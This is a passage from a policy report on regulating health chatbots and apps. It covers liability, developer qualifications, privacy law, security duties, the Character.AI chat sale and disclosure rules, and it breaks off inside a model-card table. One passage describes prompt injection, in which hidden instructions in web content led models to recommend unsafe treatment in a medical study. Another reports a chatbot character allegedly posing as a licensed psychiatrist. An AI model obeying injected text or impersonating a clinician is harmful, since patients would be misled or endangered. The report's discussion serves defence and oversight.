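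Many injured people never sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) estimated in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* that under 2% of negligent injuries to patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 led to a claim. The rate may differ for app users, who have transcripts but often don't realise that the advice was wrong. If 2% of injured users sued and half of them won full compensation, the company would pay for 1% of the harm it caused and would have little financial reason to spend much on safety.

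Lawsuits are also slow. Garcia sued in October 2024 and settled about 15 months later without a trial. In that time, users can have millions of conversations with a popular app.

Liability alone could reasonably be enough for a sleep coach, whose mistakes do little harm, but not for a symptom checker, whose worst mistakes are rare, severe and hard to prove. Europe's legal presumptions and insurance rule make lawsuits more effective, and American states could copy both. But a test with 300 simulated emergencies would probably expose an app that often tells people with chest tightness to rest, and would do so before its release.

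## What qualifications developers must have

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not license the people who write health software. Someone with no medical or engineering qualification may design a symptom checker, write its instructions and set the pass marks for its tests. American states offered software engineers a licensing exam from 2013, but only 81 people took it, and the national council that ran it discontinued it in 2019.

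The law requires some companies to appoint one qualified person, and most device makers must decide for themselves which staff are competent. Other rules limit what a company may claim about its app.

### Europe's responsible person

Every manufacturer that sells medical devices in the European Union needs at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance". The rule covers even Class I software, but not wellness apps. Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Person responsible for regulatory compliance* sets out two ways to qualify:

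- a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus at least one year of professional experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices
- four years of that experience, with no degree.

This person must make sure the company checks each device before release, keeps its technical file up to date, monitors the product after sale and reports serious incidents. The company may not penalise them for doing the job properly. A firm with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover can use an outside consultant, provided the consultant is always available to it.

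A lawyer with a year of experience doing paperwork for hip implants would therefore qualify to oversee a therapy chatbot. The rule requires no clinical experience or knowledge of language models. But it does make start-ups more likely to have someone who knows medical device law, which is useful because many founders may not realise that their chatbot is a device.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing these detailed qualifications and relaxing the duty on smaller firms to have such a person continuously available, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. The Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, records that national governments broadly welcome the wider plan, though several are wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications. Parliament expects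 to vote in early 2027, and its public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The present criteria still apply. Great Britain's older device rules have no equivalent post.

### Competence as the company defines it

The quality standard ISO 13485, which American device makers must follow, covers more people but is vaguer. It requires anyone whose work affects product quality to be competent through education, training, skills and experience. The company must work out what competence each job needs, train anyone who falls short, check whether the training worked, and keep records of all this.

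The standard doesn't specify a degree, profession or number of years of experience. The maker of a symptom checker could require an emergency physician to approve its advice on chest pain, or let a programmer do so after a short course. An auditor can object if the choice looks unreasonable for the risk, but will mostly check staff records against the company's own criteria. If the EU removes the qualification requirements for the responsible person, companies will largely set their own criteria for that post too.

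### A clinician's signature in England

Under a standard called DCB0129, a company that makes health software for the NHS in England must appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be an experienced clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, who is registered with an appropriate professional body and understands risk management. The standard does not require British registration, and in *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), a consultant's blog, Safehand asks whether it should.

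The officer oversees the risk management plan, hazard log and safety case report that suppliers have to submit under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements. A symptom checker's hazard log, for example, should cover the app telling a user who is having a heart attack to rest. The entry would list the possible causes, how bad the outcome could be, the safeguard the company has added and the remaining risk. The officer must then judge whether that risk is acceptable. A clinician who approves it carelessly may have to answer to their professional regulator, which a programmer doesn't have.

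Version 4.2 of the standard, from 2018, is still current, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. They also found that the standard lacked rules for governing AI and that nobody was checking compliance well enough. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England will publish its response before it settles the changes.

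Calling the standard "mandatory" overstates its current legal force. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the 2018 version, which is a weaker duty than having to comply with it. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards, and in February 2026 it extended the law so that this duty can bind IT suppliers directly. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers, but the 2018 version does not. For now, the pressure on suppliers comes mainly from NHS buyers, who can refuse software that lacks a safety case. A company that sells its app directly to the public does not have to follow the standard.

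Even NHS buyers may not see the latest safety case. The manufacturer must "make available" the report but need not send it to anyone. Safehand describes hospitals that struggle to find out when a new release is coming and then have to ask for the revised documents. If a chatbot's underlying model changes every few months, a hospital could easily be relying on a clinician's judgement of a version that has since been replaced.

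### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

Between 2017 and 2022 the FDA tested a way of judging the company instead of each product. In the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, the agency wanted to examine a developer once, review its products lightly or not at all, and watch how they performed in use. *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (Clinical Research News, 2019) reports that nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. The FDA stopped at nine because a federal law on paperwork requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more.

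FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes the planned "excellence appraisal". Over two to five days, assessors would interview clinical and technical staff, look at how the company had built some of its products, and study the figures by which it judged its own work. They would assess five things:

- product quality
- patient safety
- clinical responsibility, meaning how well the company runs clinical evaluations and handles matters such as labelling
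- cybersecurity
- "proactive culture", meaning whether the company looks for problems and learns from them.

A company with a short track record could have reached Level 1 and released certain low-risk software without review. Companies that had already sold and maintained products successfully could have reached Level 2 and also released some moderate-risk software without review. Riskier products, such as a new app that triaged chest pain, would still have needed a shortened review at either level.

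The pilot did not produce a usable score. The companies measured themselves in different ways, and the FDA had more than 250 overlapping indicators, which it sorted into nine categories such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version of the software). One indicator was the number of complaints in a period divided by units sold. This measure suits an app that crashes, but it is a poor one for a symptom checker, because users often don't realise that its advice was bad. The FDA had also begun its appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid limiting the design too early, and found that the results were not specific enough to base decisions on.

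FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report, found that assessors learned more from data on how well a company's processes worked than from its written procedures. A short summary of an appraisal left the FDA's reviewers with more questions than answers. They needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or the full report.

The most important finding for health apps is that an appraisal of the developer could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company that writes clean code and fixes faults within hours can still sell a chatbot that misjudges chest pain.

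The FDA also lacked the legal powers that Pre-Cert needed. It had to test the program through ordinary De Novo review, in which the special controls for one product also bind later equivalent products. Rules written for a Pre-Cert company would therefore have applied to competitors that had never joined. The agency also could not make participants hand over more information than existing law required, although they volunteered a good deal. It concluded that the program was impractical without new legislation and closed the pilot without precertifying any company. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority.

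The pilot could not have settled whether good companies make safe products, although it is sometimes cited as evidence on the question, because it covered few devices and had no comparison group. The FDA assumed from the start that rigorous development produces safe software, which is plausible, but never got far enough to test this. Companies can also change, as Fitbit did when Google bought it in 2021, during the pilot. Under the FDA's model, a takeover that affected the quality system could have triggered a new appraisal. The agency's current pilot, TEMPO, went back to selecting individual products.

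### What the app stores check

Under Apple's review guidelines, apps offering services in highly regulated fields, including healthcare, should come from the legal entity that provides the service, not from an individual developer. To enrol with Apple as an organisation, a company needs a D-U-N-S number (a nine-digit business identifier) and a person with authority to sign contracts for it. Google Play likewise requires an organisation account, with a D-U-N-S number, for medical apps. It also requires developers to declare which health features their app contains.

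These checks confirm that a company exists and that somebody can be traced, which deters fraudsters and helps an injured user find whom to sue. They don't require anyone at the company to have treated a patient, so two programmers who registered a business last month could pass. Google's declaration relies on the developer's own answers, and neither store's rules apply to a chatbot on a website.

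Apple's rule for apps that calculate drug doses works more like a real credential. These apps must come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, health insurer, pharmacy or other approved body, or have approval from the FDA or a foreign counterpart. A small developer without such a partner can therefore still qualify if a regulator approves the app. Apple has no similar rule for symptom checkers or therapy chatbots, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

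### Laws on AI that replaces or imitates professionals

American states have long made it a crime to call yourself a doctor without a licence. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, applies that principle to software. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bars companies that develop or deploy an AI from using protected professional titles in its advertising or functions, and from implying that a licensed human is giving the advice when none is. The boards that license each profession enforce the law and can seek court orders. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

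The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists the state's medical association and the union SEIU California as the law's sponsors. Both represent people whose work AI might replace, so they had an interest in the law beyond protecting patients. Still, a ban on false titles is easy to defend, because patients don't benefit from mistaking a program for a psychiatrist.

Illinois and Nevada go further for mental health and restrict the service as well as the title.

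| State | In force since | What it forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Professional titles, and wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice | Each use is a separate violation |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients | Up to $10,000 per violation |
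| Nevada | July 2025 | Claiming that an AI can provide professional mental health care, or programming it to do what would count as such care from a person | Up to $15,000 per violation |

Therapists in Illinois may still use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support. They may not let it conduct therapy conversations, even if they review the transcripts afterwards. Limbic's phone therapist, which the FDA has admitted to TEMPO with clinicians supervising, would seem to be unlawful there. An FDA decision not to enforce its own rules does not suspend state law.

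The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so the way an app is described matters as much here as it does in device law. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that Earkick, a mental health app, had stopped calling its chatbot a therapist. Ash, an app built for mental health support, blocked new users in Illinois and told them the law had banned it but not general chatbots. Ash's maker has an interest in making this complaint, but it is reasonable, because someone in Chicago who can't use Ash can still discuss their depression with a general chatbot, which may have had less testing for that purpose.

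States may sometimes be able to act under existing laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, alleging that one of its characters had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and had given a false licence number. The state relied on its ban on practising medicine without a licence. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so. If Pennsylvania's reading of its law is right, similar bans in other states could already cover chatbots that pose as doctors.

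### Credentials or tests?

The best argument for requiring clinical expertise is that people without it may not recognise a bad answer. The Dartmouth team behind Therabot first trained it on posts from internet forums, according to a 2025 account in *MIT Technology Review*, and it responded to gloomy messages with gloomy replies. A second version, trained on transcripts of real therapy sessions, offered encouragement and blamed people's problems on their mothers. The researchers saw that neither version provided good treatment, so they wrote new example conversations using evidence-based methods. A team of programmers might well have released the second version because it sounded like a therapist.

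Testing also depends on clinicians, because a test covers only the dangers its designers thought to include. It takes medical knowledge, for example, to recognize that vomiting and thirst in a person with diabetes can signal an emergency.

But employing doctors does not show that an app works. Babylon Health, a British company, employed many and ran an NHS general practice service. David Watkins, an outside cancer specialist, tested its symptom checker for years and published examples of what he considered dangerous advice, including about heart attacks. Babylon replied in 2020 that he had run about 2,400 tests and found 20 genuine errors. Watkins chose his cases to find faults, so these figures don't give the usual error rate, but one outside tester still found 20 errors that the company's clinicians had missed.

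An older study of insulin calculators better shows what each approach would catch. *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (Huckvale et al., 2015) tested 46 apps and found that 67% risked recommending a wrong dose. In 48%, the recommendations broke basic clinical assumptions, which a diabetes nurse on the team would probably have noticed. In 37%, the dose failed to update correctly when the user changed an entry, a programming fault that a nurse could easily miss. Testing exposed both kinds of error without the researchers needing to know who had written the apps.

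There is little direct evidence on whether developers with credentials produce safer apps, and none of these examples compares similar products from qualified and unqualified teams. Licensing every programmer would therefore be hard to justify. It would be expensive for small companies and take years to set up, and patients still wouldn't know whether an app's current version handles chest pain correctly. Large companies could afford it most easily, and most people now ask those companies' general chatbots about their health.

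A narrower rule seems worthwhile, requiring any app that advises people on symptoms or treatment to have a named, registered clinician approve its list of hazards and its pass marks, as DCB0129 already requires of NHS suppliers. The cost could be modest if small firms could share an outside expert, as the EU allows for its responsible person. This approval should be required before the app is tested and should never replace testing. The same reasoning suggests changing laws like the one in Illinois, which makes no exception for a chatbot that has helped patients in a trial. A state could keep its ban on untested AI therapists but lift it for a product that a regulator has reviewed and authorised for that use.

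## Data security and privacy

A woman in Seattle tells the chatbot in a mental health app she found in an app store that she is pregnant, has stopped taking her antidepressant and can't sleep. Within seconds, four companies may hold part of her message: the app's maker, the supplier of its language model, an analytics company that measures how people use the app, and a cloud company that stores the records. No single American law protects the message at every step.

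### Where the message goes

| Step | What happens there | Main US rules | Where protection stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her phone | The app holds the message, and other companies' code inside the app may record what she does | App store rules, and the FTC's ban on deception | Anyone who unlocks the phone can read it |
| App maker | Receives the message and logs the conversation | The FTC's breach rule and Washington's health-data law | In states without a privacy law, the maker's own privacy policy sets most of the limits |
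| Model supplier | Writes the reply and may keep a copy to detect misuse | Its contract with the maker, plus a duty to tell the maker of a breach | She has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name |
| Analytics company | Learns which features she used, often with an identifier for her phone | The breach rule, and Washington's consent rule if the maker shares her data | Once the data is part of an advertising profile, it is hard to trace or recall |
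| Cloud storage | Keeps the database and its backups | A duty to tell the maker of a breach | A court can order disclosure, and a bankrupt maker may sell the records |

If she lived in Lyon, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to all four companies. They could use her health data only if she explicitly consented or another ground listed in the regulation applied.

### Why a hospital's app has more protection

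The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects health information depending on who holds it. The law covers health plans, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and "business associates", meaning contractors that handle patients' information for any of these. It usually does not cover a company that sells an app directly to the public.

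*Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016), from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, describes a developer with two versions of one app. A health plan offers the first version to its members, so HIPAA applies. The developer sells the second version directly to consumers, and HIPAA does not apply as long as the developer keeps the two sets of data apart.

A doctor's recommendation does not bring an app under HIPAA either, even if the patient uses the app to send reports back to the doctor. HIPAA does apply if the doctor's practice hires the developer to counsel and monitor patients through the app, because the developer is then a business associate. Patients who use Limbic's phone therapist through Medicare should therefore have HIPAA protection that the woman in Seattle lacks.

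Patients have a right to make a hospital send their records to an app of their choice, but JD Supra reports that HIPAA no longer covers the information once an outside app receives it. The hospital may still be liable if it uses the app to provide its own services, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2019). OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT to hospitals under HIPAA contracts, but HIPAA does not protect the copy of a lab report that someone uploads to the consumer product, ChatGPT Health.

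If HIPAA covered the maker of the woman's app, it would have to assess its security risks, sign a contract with the model supplier to protect her data, and get her written authorisation before using her information for most marketing. HIPAA would still allow the sale of her data once the identifying details were removed. The law applies only to covered organisations, which Perakslis, Nolen and colleagues, in *Striking a Balance*, describe as a loophole that companies systematically exploit.

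### The FTC's breach rule

Congress partly filled this gap in 2009 by telling the FTC to write a breach rule for health records outside HIPAA. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, which the agency revised in April 2024, covers electronic health records that a company manages for an individual and that can draw information from more than one source. Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps* explains that an app only has to be able to draw from multiple sources, whether or not it does. The woman's app is covered if it can import sleep data from a watch, even if she never connects one. A chatbot that accepts only typed messages may fall outside the rule.

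Under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, a breach includes sharing health information without the user's authorisation as well as theft. The FTC does not accept a disclosure buried in a long privacy policy as meaningful consent. The app's maker must notify affected users within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the maker must also tell the FTC, and if 500 or more of them live in one state, it must tell the local media. Storage and analytics suppliers must report breaches to the app's maker. The rule applies only to "unsecured" data, so it does not require a company that loses a properly encrypted file to notify anyone.

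The first case concerned GoodRx, which sells prescription discounts and online doctor's appointments. The FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2020 the company gave Facebook, Google and other advertising platforms its users' contact details and information about their medicines and health conditions, despite promising to keep this data private. AllOnGeorgia reports that GoodRx had also displayed a "HIPAA Secure" seal, although HIPAA did not cover the company. In 2023 GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, about 0.2% of its 2022 revenue. The settlement also restricted its future data sharing, which probably mattered more than the penalty to a company of that size.

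Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) argues that the FTC has in effect turned a breach rule into a privacy rule. This is fair, but the rule protects privacy weakly. It doesn't require companies to encrypt data or test their security, and it lets them share health data with anyone if users clearly agree.

The FTC has also rarely enforced the rule, bringing only two cases in the 14 years it was enforceable before being revised. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) describes a new priority under the current administration, which is to stop data brokers from passing sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. That would not help the woman in Seattle if her app sent her data to an American advertiser.

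### What Washington state adds

Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024. A company needs consent to collect more health data than the service the user requested requires, and separate consent to share it. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Users can ask for a list of the companies that received their data and have that data deleted, including from backups. They can also sue, which neither HIPAA nor the FTC's rule allows.

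The Act covers small companies and nonprofits as well as large firms, and its definition of health data includes what a company infers from other information. If the app's maker inferred from the woman's shopping that she was pregnant, that inference would count as health data. Nevada has a similar law, but users there cannot sue under it. New York's governor vetoed a health privacy bill in December 2025. Two people who use the same app can therefore have different rights depending on where they live.

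### Duties before release and after a breach

Most of the American rules above apply only when a company collects, shares or loses data. Some others require the company to do security work before release.

| App | Before release | After a breach |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer app outside device law | No federal security review | Notice to users within 60 days, if the FTC's rule covers the app |
| US app run for a hospital or health plan | Risk analysis and supplier contracts under HIPAA | The maker tells the hospital or plan, and patients must hear within 60 days |
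| US connected device that needs FDA review | Security plan, evidence and component list | Security fixes, plus notice under HIPAA or the FTC's rule if either applies |
| EU app that handles health data on a large scale | Data protection impact assessment | Usually a report to the data protection authority within 72 hours, and notice to users if the risk to them is high |
| German prescribable app | The same assessment, a security certificate and a penetration test | The same EU duties |
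| App bought by the NHS in England | The same kind of assessment and the NHS's technology criteria | Similar duties under UK law |

In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements since March 2023 for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. An application to the FDA must include a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release, evidence that the maker's processes keep the device reasonably secure, and a "software bill of materials", which lists the device's software components, including free and purchased ones. If a common component turns out to have a flaw, the maker can use the list to check quickly whether its app is affected. But the list doesn't show what a model supplier does with the conversations it receives.

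The FDA has also recommended security measures specific to AI. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) describes draft guidance that supplements the agency's general advice on device security. According to HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the recommendations include checking training data for tampering, screening inputs, controlling access and watching for unusual behaviour. Applications to the FDA should include a threat model, which sets out who might attack the device, how, and what the maker has done about it.

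Section 524B has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to wellness apps, general chatbots or devices that need no FDA application, and the FDA treats security mainly as a question of physical safety. The agency's 2016 guidance on security after release excludes the loss of confidential information from its definition of "patient harm". The FDA would treat a flaw that let an intruder make an insulin app recommend a fatal dose as much more serious than one that leaked the diary of every user of a therapy app.

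Europe's impact assessment focuses on privacy. Before a company begins to process health data on a large scale, it must describe what it will collect and why, show that it needs the data, assess the risks to users and set out its safeguards. If the risk remains high despite these safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts. Otherwise it normally keeps the assessment private, so a careless company can understate the risks without any outsider noticing until something goes wrong.

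Germany requires outside proof of security for apps that doctors can prescribe and public health insurers pay for. Since January 2025, the maker has needed a certificate that the app meets a technical guideline from the national cybersecurity agency. The guideline covers mobile apps, web apps and the servers behind them. The maker must also commission a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. German rules forbid using patients' data for advertising.

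Germany's earlier system relied more on manufacturers' own declarations. In 2022 the volunteer security group Zerforschung found that it could access users' records in two apps already on the government's approved list, one for depression and one for breast cancer. This case suggests that a declaration alone is not enough for an app that stores a diagnosis, even though certification costs money and delays updates.

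In England, NHS buyers use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. Suppliers must provide documents such as an impact assessment and recent penetration test results. Each buyer makes its own judgement, so one hospital may accept evidence that another rejects. Neither the German nor the English checks protect people who download an app themselves rather than getting it through a prescription or the NHS.

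### Risks particular to generative AI

Unlike a step counter, which stores numbers, a chatbot stores whatever people confide in it. The volunteers who gave Roy Chowdhury and Garimella their ChatGPT histories averaged 12 health conversations each. Someone who stole such a history could learn about a person's illnesses, relationships and fears, and when each began.

Companies have a good reason to keep users' conversations, because they can't find dangerous advice without reading some of them. The monitoring that regulators want after release therefore conflicts with privacy. In its summary of the UK Commission's call for evidence, the MHRA (2026) reports that some respondents worried monitoring would give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential data. A company could reduce the conflict by reviewing a sample of conversations, removing names first, and deleting the rest on a fixed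 date.

A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. These could include chats about health deleted by users who had no part in the dispute. The order remained in force until September.

Developers may also train their models on users' conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. All six appeared to use consumers' chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. OpenAI has said that it does not train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT Health. The FTC could treat breaking this promise as deception, but the promise doesn't cover health questions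 asked in ordinary ChatGPT.

A model can sometimes repeat its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early language model. Some contained names and contact details. Developers now filter training data and block many such replies. Ordinary software faults can also expose conversations. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. A title such as "Stopping sertraline while pregnant" could reveal a user's pregnancy and medication.

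If a health chatbot searches the web or opens documents, outsiders can hide instructions in that material, and the model may follow them as if they came from the app's maker. It could then give harmful advice or disclose records the app can access.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee and colleagues ran simulated consultations with three small commercial models and tampered with the text that reached the model in 108 of them. The model recommended the unsafe or unsuitable treatment that the tampered text called for in 102 of those 108 consultations (94%). Developers have since released stronger models, so this rate may not apply to a current app. But the study shows that a model can pass a test with honest patients and still fail when someone tampers with its input.

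The safest response is to limit what the app can do. A sleep-coaching app with no access to medical records can't reveal them, however a request is worded. If an app needs records, ordinary software outside the language model can restrict it to those of the logged-in user.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

User data can also pass to a new owner when a company fails. Character.AI, the company behind the companion chatbot in the Garcia case, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company stored every exchange between users and its characters on its servers. Character.AI is not a health company, but people discuss their mental health with companion chatbots, and HIPAA does not cover what they write.

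Character.AI planned to auction its assets, including its archive of chats. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the archive included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and the only bidder disclosed by late November had been set up a day before its selection. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that the company had promised users it would never sell their data. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella (2026) quotes Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, who criticized a sale to the highest bidder "without instituting meaningful safeguards".

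The company owes money to creditors, and its platform is worth more if customers can continue their conversations. Users' legal rights may also stay much the same if a buyer takes over the old privacy policy. But users chose to trust one company, and they couldn't have judged a buyer that did not yet exist.

Bankruptcy law gives health app users limited protection. Even if a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal data, the court can approve a transfer after appointing an ombudsman to advise it on users' privacy. Even Washington State's strict health privacy law exempts transfers in bankruptcy from its requirement for users' signed authorisation, if the buyer takes on the law's duties.

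In early December the company announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that a buyer had won with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Adults' data will move with the platform, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. This meets the states' most urgent objection but leaves adults relying on the new owner to protect their data. A stronger rule would require the seller to ask each user before transferring health-related chats and to delete the chats of those who don't reply. This would lower the sale price, giving companies a reason to store less data.

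### How well apps protect data in practice

The largest study of health apps' data practices dates back to 2021. In *Mobile health and privacy*, Tangari and colleagues examined 20,991 apps in the Australian Google Play store. They found code that could collect or share users' data in 88% of the apps but saw only 4% transmit any, both of which Medical Device Network cites. The 4% figure comes from automated tests of 15,838 apps. Such tests can miss what an app sends after someone logs in and uses it for weeks, so the true share was probably higher. Of the transmissions the researchers saw, 23% travelled over insecure connections.

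In early 2026, the company Oversecured scanned ten Android mental health apps with a combined 14.7 million downloads and reported 1,575 security weaknesses, 54 of which it rated highly severe. Oversecured sells scanning software, so it benefits from alarming results. A weakness is also not proof that anyone stole data, and ten apps can't represent the whole market. Even so, the scan suggests that penetration testing before release would find many weaknesses in some apps.

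Neither study measured what happens after data reaches a company's servers, where chatbot conversations are held most of the time. Researchers can monitor data leaving a phone, but they can't see whether the model supplier keeps a copy or an employee reads it. Finding out would require an audit, either with the company's cooperation or on a regulator's order.

In the United Kingdom, 61% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that current regulation deals well enough with data governance and privacy, HTN reports. The MHRA's breakdown shows that 82% of patients and members of the public disagreed, compared with 37% of industry respondents, 48% of whom thought the rules were sufficient. People chose whether to respond, so these figures don't represent the British public. Companies may also know about duties that patients have never heard of, such as impact assessments,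 so publishing a summary of each assessment might help.

### Is security part of the proposed tests?

Innolitics lists ten test elements from the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper. The one on staying within scope includes hostile inputs, but none tests whether the app keeps users' information confidential. The audit logs covered by the proposed file on foundation models could help investigators after a breach but wouldn't prevent one.

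The omission is understandable because Section 524B already requires security evidence from connected devices, and Congress gave the FDA no general power over privacy. But a reviewer could approve a therapy chatbot that gives excellent advice and sends every conversation to an advertiser, as long as the sharing didn't affect the treatment. The FTC might act, but the advertiser would already have the data.

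A confidentiality test would be easy to add to the benchmark. Testers could fill the app's database with invented patients, then try to make the chatbot reveal one patient's records to another. They could also watch where the app sends its data during the test and compare the destinations with the privacy policy.

The pass mark for data leaks would need different reasoning from the one for medical errors. The earlier calculation for tests with no failures works only if future users resemble the test cases, but an attacker who finds the one message in a million that exposes another user's records can send it repeatedly. Testing can reveal leaks but can't rule out others, so reviewers should also check that the app's design prevents the model from accessing one user's records during another user's conversation.

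## What must be disclosed, and to whom

If an FDA reviewer discovers that a therapy chatbot can open other users' records, the manufacturer will hear about it, but its customers probably won't, because the agency keeps most of an application confidential. European notified bodies do the same. Doctors, patients and the public each get a shorter account of the app than the reviewers do.

| Audience | What they get | When | Who checks it |
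|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or notified body | Design, data, test results and known risks | Before sale if the device needs review, otherwise on request | Reviewers and inspectors |
| Clinician or buyer | Labelling, plus whatever the contract requires | Before purchase and during use | Mostly the buyer |
| User | In the EU and some US states, a notice that the app is an AI | Usually at the start of a chat | Authorities or courts, usually after a complaint |
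| Public | Device records and app-store labels | After authorisation or listing | Regulators check some device records; stores rely mainly on developers |

### Regulators

A company that needs FDA authorisation must explain what its app is for, how it works and how the company tested it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommends describing the training data and comparing performance between groups of patients. The draft includes an example of a model card, a structured summary of an AI model's purpose, training and testing, and where it fails. Reviewers can ask for more information. Knowingly giving the agency false information is a federal crime.

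Every maker of a medical device in the European Union keeps a technical file, but authorities see the file for a self-declared Class I app only if they ask. Makers of wellness apps and general chatbots do not have to provide device regulators with a file.

### Clinicians and buyers

American hospitals have had their own disclosure rule since January 2025, but it is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic record systems. Nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, according to the California Department of Justice (2026). ONC published the rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024. It covers predictive tools that record-system developers supply as part of their certified products, including both simple risk calculators and language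 models.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists 31 "source attributes" that the developer must provide for each tool. They include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, when not to use it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how often it is updated. The developer must also analyse and reduce the tool's risks and publish a summary of how it does so.

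A hospital can use this information to spot a tool that nobody outside the company has tested. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a tool made by the record-system company Epic that hundreds of hospitals were already using. The tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

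But the rule lets developers mark some attributes as "not available", including tests on outside data and evidence about patients' outcomes. These would have helped most with the sepsis tool. Developers also certify their own compliance. ONC (2024) states in its guide to the rule that no test procedure exists and that the requirements do not guarantee a tool's quality. A tool that a hospital builds or buys from another company is exempt unless the record system's developer supplies it. The rule therefore never covered symptom checkers that patients download from an app store.

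In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and ending the model-card requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but still ends the model-card requirement. It also ends the risk-management duty, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. GAO, Congress's auditor, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026 in *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes under the old rule.

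After that, hospitals will have to demand the information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) advises buyers to require all 31 attributes at purchase and again at every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Free templates can help both. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation offers one based on the 31 attributes, and the AMA's *AI tool evaluation guide* lists five areas to check, including whether the test data resemble the buyer's own patients.

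The FDA has separate expectations for decision-support software whose makers want to stay outside device law. In its January 2026 guidance, it asks makers to describe the intended users and patients and to tell the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unusual, in addition to providing the plain-language summary of method, data and validation studies mentioned earlier. Nobody checks the documentation before the software is sold. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the information can go in a manual, on a label or in the software itself, provided clinicians can find and understand it.

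### A model card for a symptom checker

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes a widely used card, the *Applied Model Card Template* (2024). The example below follows its main headings to describe a symptom checker that is still in testing. The app and all the details and figures are invented.

| Field | What the maker might write |
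|---|---|
| Release stage and version | Supervised trial, version 0.9, not on public sale |
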